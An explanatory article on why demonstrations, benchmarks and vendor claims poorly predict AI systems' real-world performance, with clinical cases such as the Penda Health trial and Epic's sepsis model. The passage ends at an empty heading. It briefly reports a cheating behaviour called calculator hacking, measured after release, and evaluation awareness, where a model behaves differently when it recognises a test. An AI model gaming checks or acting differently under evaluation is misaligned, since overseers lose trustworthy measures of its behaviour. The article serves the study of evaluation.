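# How well demonstrations, evaluations and vendor claims predict what AI systems do in real use

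## What is being predicted, and from what evidence?

Deployment is the use of an AI system on real cases, where its outputs have consequences. People who buy, approve or release a system have to judge it beforehand from demonstrations, test results and the seller's statements. The deployment gap is the difference between the result they predict and the result someone later measures. A system may do better or worse in use than its tests suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. How far a prediction can go wrong depends a good deal on what the buyer is trying to predict and what evidence the buyer has.

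Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a system that warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. The seller shows an alarm that went off five hours before anyone on the ward noticed trouble, and says the system is 90% accurate. The hospital's managers have to guess how many alarms the nurses will get next year, how many of those will justify checking on the patient, and whether fewer patients will die.

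### The kinds of evidence

The 90% is a vendor claim, a statement by the seller about a system's performance or benefit. A buyer who has only the claim cannot tell which cases the figure covers or how they were scored. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, give the example of an "11% hallucination rate" (hallucinations are made-up content) and note that such figures rarely come with an answer to "11% of what". Some claims are backed by a study. OpenAI makes the language model used in AI Consult, a clinical tool. It announced that clinicians at Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool than colleagues did without it. Those numbers come from a study of 39,849 patient visits, so a buyer can at least ask how the researchers defined an error.

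The alarm on the laptop is a demonstration, which shows the system on cases the presenter chose or prepared. It establishes that the system can do the task at least once, but the buyer does not see the cases the presenter left out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare many systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats it as a measuring instrument, much like an examination for models, and argues that a score supports a wider conclusion only under conditions that someone has to state and defend. A benchmark normally includes neither the buyer's own cases nor the people who would work with the answers.

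In an internal test, which is closer to the product, the developer scores the finished model on cases from the same population that supplied the training data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with external validation, which uses data from places or times that played no part in building the model, such as other hospitals or later years. Its worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019. An external validation that uses stored records does not show whether the model can handle data as they arrive in routine use.

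In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while the people who act on those cases cannot see its outputs. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, used this method to test a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. They measured its AUROC, here the probability that the model ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.90 in the developers' own test but 0.50 on 523 kidneys from the live clinic, because the model flagged every one. Much of the problem was the images' file format. Fixing it raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. No clinician acted on the outputs. This kept the infants safe, but it also meant the trial could not show how clinicians would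 have acted. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a worldwide review that found "huge variations" in how teams run silent trials and what they measure.

In a pilot, staff see the system's outputs on a limited scale, to help decide whether to use it more widely. Schwartz and Waters compare the lessons from pilots to medical case reports, which are full of local detail and hard to compare across sites. A pilot with no comparison group also can't show what would have happened without the system.

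A randomised trial provides the comparison by choosing at random who works with the system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. But the team followed patients for only 14 days, in one private urban network, with one version of one model, and 9,691 patients were too few to detect rare harms. Many trials are even narrower. The review *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites an earlier survey of 39 randomised trials of AI tools, 59% of which took place at a single centre.

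This order reflects closeness to real use, which is not quite the same as quality. A careful external validation on 50,000 records can teach a buyer more about error rates than a two-week pilot with six volunteers. Records from full deployment also have limits. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines driverless cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes to a federal regulator. Accurate reports may still not show which companies are safer, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash. To support a comparison, the data must match the claim in the outcome recorded, the exposure (the number of opportunities for the event), the conditions of use and the alternative the system is compared with.

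### Four things a buyer may want to predict

A forecast about an AI system can be about whether its outputs are correct, what people do with them, the final outcome in health, cost or harm, or the net benefit over earlier practice. The trial at Penda has results on all four, and improvement on one did not always come with improvement on the others.

AI Consult reads the clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert when it finds a critical problem. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

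The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their handling of it was unjustified in 72% of cases. The tool still seems to have changed the care they gave. In a separate review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the record showed an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high among officers with the tool.

Patients' health did not measurably improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure meant unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. Agweyu and colleagues had made the trial large enough to detect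 a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A reduction that large now looks unlikely, though a modest one remains possible.

The evidence on net benefit is partial and covers only money. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool, a net saving on those two items. The team did this analysis after the fact and notes that the total cost of owning such a system could change the result.

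Someone who correctly forecast sound advice and better treatment plans would therefore still have been wrong to forecast half as many treatment failures. The trial does not contradict OpenAI's figure for diagnostic errors, but a buyer who reads that figure as a measure of recovery is assuming that fewer errors lead to better recovery.

Buyers often have to add that step, because evidence on the later outcomes is scarce. Fryback and Thornbury published a finer scale for radiology in 1991. Its six levels are technical feasibility, diagnostic accuracy, effects on doctors' thinking, effects on treatment decisions, patient outcomes and costs to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied it to 173 AI products with European certification as of March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of the products. For another 35%, the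 papers covered only feasibility or accuracy. The remaining 31% had some published evidence on decisions, patients or costs. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor.

### Direction, ranking and level

Predictive validity is how closely scores on a test track the later outcome the test is meant to predict. Schwartz's *Measuring What Matters* explains two of the other kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it names, and a result has external validity if it carries over to other settings, populations and times. A test might measure medical knowledge very well and still poorly predict how patients fare.

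A prediction can succeed to different degrees. It may get only the direction of change right (deaths on the ward will fall), rank rival systems correctly (this product will do better here than that one), or get the level right (nurses will see 14 alarms for every hundred patients). The hospital needs only a correct ranking to choose between two vendors. It needs the direction to decide whether to buy at all, because even the top-ranked of five products may leave the ward worse off. It needs the level to plan staffing.

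Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new language models would misbehave after release by having each one answer stored conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They scored the direction of change separately from the rate itself. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and on which they could compare methods, their forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. An older test made of deliberately difficult prompts got it right 54% of the time, close to chance. The rate was harder to predict. For one form of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many.

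In at least one field, image recognition, benchmarks have predicted how models will rank on new data better than how accurate they will be. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike the standard ImageNet dataset as possible, apart from its size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

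In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose ranking AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal) by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a system's rank on a test and its rank on cases outside that test. They report on a contest among 149 teams that had a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings had the same order, and 0 means they were unrelated. In the planning track, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the order largely held even though average scores fell by 11.3 points. In the execution track it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams that result could easily be due to chance, and Patel and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The hidden evaluation was also a test, so the 0.69 does not show that the order would hold in real use.

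A perfectly accurate forecast of levels would also give direction and ranking, but an approximate one may not. If two products differ by one point and each forecast may be off by three, the forecasts can't reliably rank them.

### What the seller's 90% could mean

Suppose the hospital runs the warning system on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom later deteriorate. The system estimates each patient's risk and raises an alarm at 20% or above. The numbers are invented.

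| Estimated risk | Alarm? | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 135 | 40 | 95 |
| 10% | No | 165 | 8 | 157 |
| 1% | No | 700 | 2 | 698 |
| All | | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system raises an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it raises no alarm, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Accuracy is the share of all patients the system classifies correctly, here 895 of 1,000. A seller may fairly round that to 90%, although a system that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.

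The AUROC compares each of the 50 patients who deteriorated with each of the 950 who did not, which makes 47,500 pairs. A pair scores one point if the deteriorating patient has the higher estimated risk and half a point if the two risks are equal. The total is 43,010 points, and dividing it by 47,500 gives an AUROC of 0.91.

Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes, and here it is poor. The estimates add up to about 105 expected cases, but 50 occurred. If the vendor halved every estimate, the expected number would drop to 52 and the system would be close to well calibrated, with the same alarms and the same AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though women at extremely high risk of cancer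 would then be advised against advanced surgery.

They also hold that good discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk, which the AUROC measures) and good calibration are not enough to justify using a model. That depends on the consequences of its errors. For ovarian surgery, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The invented hospital would get somewhat more than two false alarms for each true one. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes up three minutes of a nurse's time and a missed patient may die.

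PPV also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but the system moves to a ward where 1% of patients deteriorate instead of 5%, PPV drops to about 7%, because the system raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones among 1,000 patients. If the seller had tested the system on a dataset in which half the patients deteriorated, PPV would have been 89%. To predict what their nurses will face, the managers therefore also need the base rates in the seller's test and on their own wards.

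## Why do results change between the test and real use?

A different base rate is one of several reasons a system can perform differently on the hospital's wards than in the seller's test. Sometimes neither the system nor the patients have changed, and the test score was high by chance. These causes affect the results differently, so a buyer who has results from both places can often work out which one is responsible.

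### Choosing the best score

Suppose ten vendors sell systems that are all correct on 80% of cases, and a buyer tests each system on a separate sample of 100 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Most scores will fall between 76% and 84%, but the highest of the ten will be about 86% on average. The buyer picks the system with that score, and in use it is correct 80% of the time. With a hundred vendors, the top score would be about 89%.

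Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 public benchmarks for language models. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how much the selection of tasks had inflated the top model's score. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems attempted 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for first at 79.2%, and correcting for the inflation lowers their score to 78.3%. This 0.9-point difference is much smaller than the six points in the example of the ten vendors, partly because the test is larger and the systems all face the same tasks. It still matters for claims of a new record, because the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in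 2025 and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation.

The inflation in test scores comes from the limited number of questions, so keeping the questions secret does not reduce it. A test needs about four times as many questions to halve the inflation.

Developers can also choose which scores to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and published only the best one. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points from a base of 1,200. Part of such an increase may be real if the variants differ in quality.

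To check for the winner's curse, a buyer can rank the systems on half of the cases and score them again on the other half. If luck put the winner on top, its score will drop while the average over all systems stays about the same. Xu and colleagues did this 200 times for each benchmark, and the winner's score differed between the halves by 2.38 points on average. The curse is somewhat stronger on half a benchmark than on the whole because there are fewer tasks. Luck of this size would explain only part of a ten-point loss in real use.

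### A different base rate

Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and let b be the base rate. The system correctly flags a share of all cases equal to sensitivity × b, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − b). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule for PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

If a system correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases, and half of all cases are positive, then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, of the cases it flags as positive really are. That share falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%, when 2% of cases are positive.

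| Base rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% | 90% |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so the seller's claim of "90% accurate" would be true in all four places. Using odds makes it easy to work out by hand how likely an alarm is to be correct. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 49 (a base rate of 2%) become 9 to 49.

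*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that PPV does not change in proportion to the base rate. Small changes in the base rate matter most when the event is rare. A fall from 2% to 1% nearly halves this system's PPV, while a fall from 50% to 49% hardly changes it.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct can fall when the events it looks for are rarer in real use than in the test. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) gives an unusual example, because it follows a single detector and the truth is known in every case. The detector treats a sudden move in the price of US share-index futures as the sign of an official economic announcement. Huang and colleagues ran it on three sets of dates and compared its detections with the official calendars. All of its detections were correct when every date had an announcement, 91% were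 correct when 82% of dates had one, and 18.3% were correct when 10.5% did. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third set, while Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. This is a good check of the arithmetic but a generous test of forecasting, because the researchers used the sensitivity they had measured on those same dates, which a buyer would not know in advance.

A test set with almost no negative cases provides almost no information about false alarms, even if it is large. If a change in base rate fully explains a disappointing PPV, sensitivity and specificity will be the same as in the test, and putting the local base rate into the PPV formula will give the new PPV.

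### A different mix of cases

Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because each is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose a system catches 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. In a test set where 80% of the sick patients have advanced disease, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In a screening clinic where only 40% of the sick patients do, the same system's sensitivity is 74%, even if the base rate is the same.

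A model can do better at a new site if the site has more of the cases that are easy for it to classify, as Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) note in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. They add that a developer could exploit this by filling a test set with easy negatives.

Evaluators can check whether a different mix of cases explains a drop in detection rate by scoring each type of case separately and reweighting the test results by the local mix. If the system still catches 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, the mix accounts for the whole drop. If it now catches only 45% of the early ones, something else has changed, and the way the new site records its data is worth checking. At one hospital, a model can learn to associate disease with the particular machine that took an X-ray or with a blood test ordered at a weekend. Those associations help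 it make predictions at that hospital but may be useless at the next.

Lasko and colleagues trace the problem of models failing at new sites back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which later failed on data from elsewhere. They suspect that real differences between sites cause many such failures, but know of no experiment that has compared how many come from these differences with how many come from avoidable mistakes in building the model.

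### Information from after the decision

One avoidable mistake is to test a model on information that nobody would have when making the decision. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients die during their stay. The completed records of 12 of those 20 patients, and of 2 survivors, include a code for cardiac arrest. A model that flags these records finds 60% of the deaths, and 86% of its flags are correct. On the day of admission, when a doctor might want the prediction, none of the 14 records has the code yet, so the model flags nobody.

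Hospitals finalise diagnostic billing codes only after a patient leaves, so a model making predictions during the stay would not have the final codes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three types of model using only these codes predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that had many more inputs from the same database. Codes for brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The paper also reviewed 100 published prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something during the same hospital stay, 37 (40%) used these codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. The review does not show how much the models in those 37 studies depended on the codes, or how common the mistake is in models built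 on hospitals' private data.

Other leaks are harder to spot. A developer may include the records of patients with sepsis only up to its onset, but everyone else's up to discharge, so a model can use the length of a record to tell who had sepsis. *Label leakage unmasked* examines public autism-screening datasets in which the answers to a questionnaire both determine the label and serve as the model's inputs. A model can score very well on these datasets just by learning to add up the answers.

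A very high score that depends on a few inputs is suspicious, and so is a score that drops sharply when the system first runs on live cases. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and finding out when the record system actually stored each input. An input's name can suggest that it was available earlier than it was. In US billing data, for example, coders add the "present on admission" flag after they have assigned the codes.

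### Errors that add up over many steps

Errors can compound when an agent takes many steps, a problem that systems with a single output do not have. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one failure ruins the task, a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. At 0.99 per step, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.61, and the probability falls below one half at 69 steps. At 0.999 per step, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.95. A difference of less than one percentage point in a single-step test can therefore lead to a very large difference in the share of tasks completed.

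*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula only as a baseline, because steps are often not independent. Dependence can make the success rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose no step ever fails in half of all tasks, while each step in the other half succeeds with probability 0.98. The average success rate per step is still 0.99, but 68% of 50-step tasks succeed instead of 61%, because the failures are concentrated in half of the tasks.

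A step can also become harder when it is part of a longer task, which makes the result worse. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, using chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Squaring the first result to forecast the task twice as long gives 76% success at step 48, but the model was already down to 72% at step 24. Most of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop, on longer chains. Both tests used artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work.

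It has been hard to determine how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. As Zhao recounts, Ord gave up this idea in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data cannot establish that either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same apparent decline.

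Recovering from errors may matter as much as avoiding them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error, about 60% survive.

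Real agents have often failed to recover from their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) returned computer-using agents to situations where their own earlier attempts had gone wrong. The strongest agents recovered unaided in only 22% to 24% of cases, though the best of them completed 85% of tasks on a related test when starting from scratch. These situations were hard by design, since the agent had already failed in them once. Agents do better when they are alerted to the mistake. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but did badly when no error signal appeared. The simple formula is therefore likely to be too pessimistic for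 work like programming, where many mistakes produce an error message, and less so for work like preparing spreadsheets, where a wrong figure can remain without triggering an error.

If accumulating errors are the cause, the agent will fail more often on longer tasks than on shorter ones of the same kind, even though it still does well on the individual steps.

### Failures too rare for the test

A system can pass every case in a test and still fail sometimes in real use. If it fails 3% of the time, its chance of passing 100 independent cases is 0.97 to the power 100, or about 5%. After 100 cases without a failure, the usual upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3%. For n cases without a failure, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that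 drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to safety tests of language models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none in a test of 313 prompts. Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers.

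Even that number assumes the cases are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that documents often are not. If a system reads one supplier's invoice correctly, it will probably read the next 50 from that supplier correctly too, so those 50 add much less evidence than 50 independent invoices would.

AI systems are used far more after release than in testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends explicitly converting the failure rate into an expected number of failures by multiplying it by the number of uses. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a million uses produce about 1,000 failures. After release, OpenAI measured calculator hacking at 35.2 cases per 100,000. At that rate, about 70% of tests with 1,000 conversations would include no cases.

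If a hospital sees no failures in 100 test cases and then a 1% failure rate in use, it can't conclude that the system got worse, because 100 cases were too few to rule out a 1% rate. Only a rate above the upper confidence limit from the test points to a cause other than chance.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A benchmark can include plenty of the right cases and still measure something other than what the buyer wants. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants. Benchmarks usually score them by whether their code passes its tests, but an earlier study of GitHub Copilot found known types of security weakness in about 40% of its completions. If 90% of an assistant's programs pass their tests and 40% of those are insecure, only 54% of its programs both work and are secure.

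Sometimes a model is tested on a slightly different question from the one it will be used to answer. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would survive with normal hospital care. Its developers wanted to use it to decide who could safely go home, and stated their assumption that the two questions had similar answers for low-risk patients. The assumption was wrong for patients with asthma. They survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, and they would have been in great danger at home.

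In such cases, systems usually still do as well on the original measure in real use. The programs still pass their tests, but the outcome the buyer cares about is disappointing. Rewarding developers for the score tends to make the problem worse, since they can raise the score without improving anything else.

Leaked test questions also make a model's score higher than its ability warrants. Suppose a language model can correctly answer 60% of new questions, but 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%, but it will correctly answer only 60% of users' new questions. A sign of leakage is that the model scores better on old, public questions than on equally difficult ones written after its training data ended. Even new questions can give a misleading score, because a model may behave differently when it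 recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

The figure from real use can also be the faulty one. Lasko and colleagues point out that a new site may define the predicted condition more strictly than the developer did, which lowers the measured performance of an unchanged model. Lin and colleagues note that California has changed what driverless car companies must report, so a difference between two years may partly reflect the new rules. It helps to check that both figures count the same thing before looking for a cause.

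### Why real use can go better than the test

Some of these causes can raise results as well as lower them, and a few others mostly raise them.

In medicine, the best-documented reason is local tuning. Lasko and colleagues report that when developers add a new site's data to a model's training and test sets, its performance at that site rises to match the original site's. At a third site, the same model may perform little better than chance. The model for infants' kidneys recovered in a similar way between its two silent trials, so a buyer who treated the first trial as final would have badly misjudged the model.

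Upgrades can make an AI system better than an old test suggests. An agent's ability is often summarised by its 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human would take) that it completes half the time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents tested 14 months ago would have had a quarter of today's horizon. Under Ord's original half-life assumption, which is only a rough guide, an agent that used to complete half of all one-hour tasks would now complete 84% of them. But an upgraded model is a different system from the one tested, and an average improvement does not guarantee an improvement on the buyer's own tasks.

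People also change how they use a system as they get to know it. Staff at the screening clinic might learn that the system is unreliable on early disease and use it only for cases that look advanced. If they can tell the two apart, its sensitivity on the cases they give it rises from 74% to 95%, with no change to the software. Companies similarly limit how long agents work on their own. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds 90% of the time, against 61% for fifty steps. How much a person's check adds depends on whether they notice the errors. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were confident while missing defects that had no visible symptoms.

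### Mondal and Bhardwaj's scheme

Mondal and Bhardwaj sort the reasons for disappointing results into three groups. "Proxy displacement" means measuring something convenient, such as whether code passes its tests, in place of the real goal. "Distributional concealment" means that an average hides bad results for some people or places. This overlaps with the effects of a changed mix of cases. "Temporal collapse" means treating good results with the tool today as a sign of lasting ability. For example, a student may finish more homework with a chatbot but remember less of it a month later.

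Unlike the causes above, temporal collapse concerns what happens to the users. A test could correctly predict every output of a tutoring system and still fail to predict what its students will know next year.

The scheme is much less useful for explaining lucky top scores, records completed after the event, errors that multiply and failures too rare to show up in a test. These can all produce a gap between the test and real use even when everyone agrees on the right measure, and they need different remedies. For example, following users for a year will not correct a score that was too high because the test had only 50 questions. The scheme also lists only reasons a system might do worse than its test, so it doesn't help predict when one will do better.

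Mondal and Bhardwaj collected cases in which AI systems scored well on benchmarks but were less useful in practice. Their abstract gives the number of cases as 28, though other parts of the paper give 25 and 24. Because they selected only cases of this kind, the collection cannot show how often AI systems fail to live up to their tests. Some of the entries also don't describe measured failures. In the entry on tutoring software, students gained about as much on practised problems as they would have with a human tutor, but researchers seldom measured whether the skill carried over to new ones. For AI-written summaries, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer the harm from general research on memory.

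## Do clinical AI models perform as well elsewhere as their developers report?

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered the published tests of Epic's prediction tools, including the favourable ones, to see how often the company's figures hold up. Epic, an American company with about 41% of the US market for hospital record systems, builds these tools into its software and tells customers what AUROC each one achieved in Epic's own tests. The review found 22 outside studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and averaged the results for each tool that had at least two studies.

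| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |

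Epic's figure was higher for all five tools, by amounts ranging from 0.01 for deterioration to 0.15 for missed appointments. A sixth tool, which predicts deaths in intensive care, had one outside study. The tool's AUROC at the Mayo Clinic was 0.89, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported.

Some of the larger gaps partly reflect which patients the researchers studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, covered only people with cancer, whose risks are probably more alike and so harder to rank. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82. A hospital considering the tool for older people in general should therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.82 than to the average of 0.76, though even 0.82 is well below 0.89.

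The readmission tool's lowest result came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. Four US hospitals that tried the tool on their general inpatients had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76, so Epic's figure of 0.73 was about right for them. Patel and colleagues count it among three tools that fell short of Epic's figures, because the confidence intervals do not overlap, but after rounding both intervals include 0.73.

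### The spread between hospitals

Performance also varied widely between hospitals, which the averages don't show. For every tool, at least 93% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies and sites rather than from chance. Nine hospitals in one network ran the same sepsis model, and its AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

The 95% confidence interval for the sepsis average is 0.61 to 0.70, but a buyer wants to know how the model will do at one particular hospital. The 11 results have a standard deviation of about 0.06. If they were a random sample, a rough 95% range for the next hospital would be 0.50 to 0.79, so the model might be useless there or might do as well as Epic reported.

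Part of the spread between hospitals is predictable. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions) had the lowest AUROCs. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A hospital knows these things about its patients before it buys a model, so a large cancer centre could have expected a result towards the bottom of the range.

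### The first sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that makes organs fail, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic built its first sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes.

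In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUROC as 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's information sheet. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays, or about 7,000. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would check 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

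Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

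The threshold was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have helped them. But about 40% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, or some 680 people, had not received antibiotics promptly either. The model therefore identified about a fifth of the patients who most needed a warning, and it flagged about 38 patients for each one it identified.

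### What counts as sepsis

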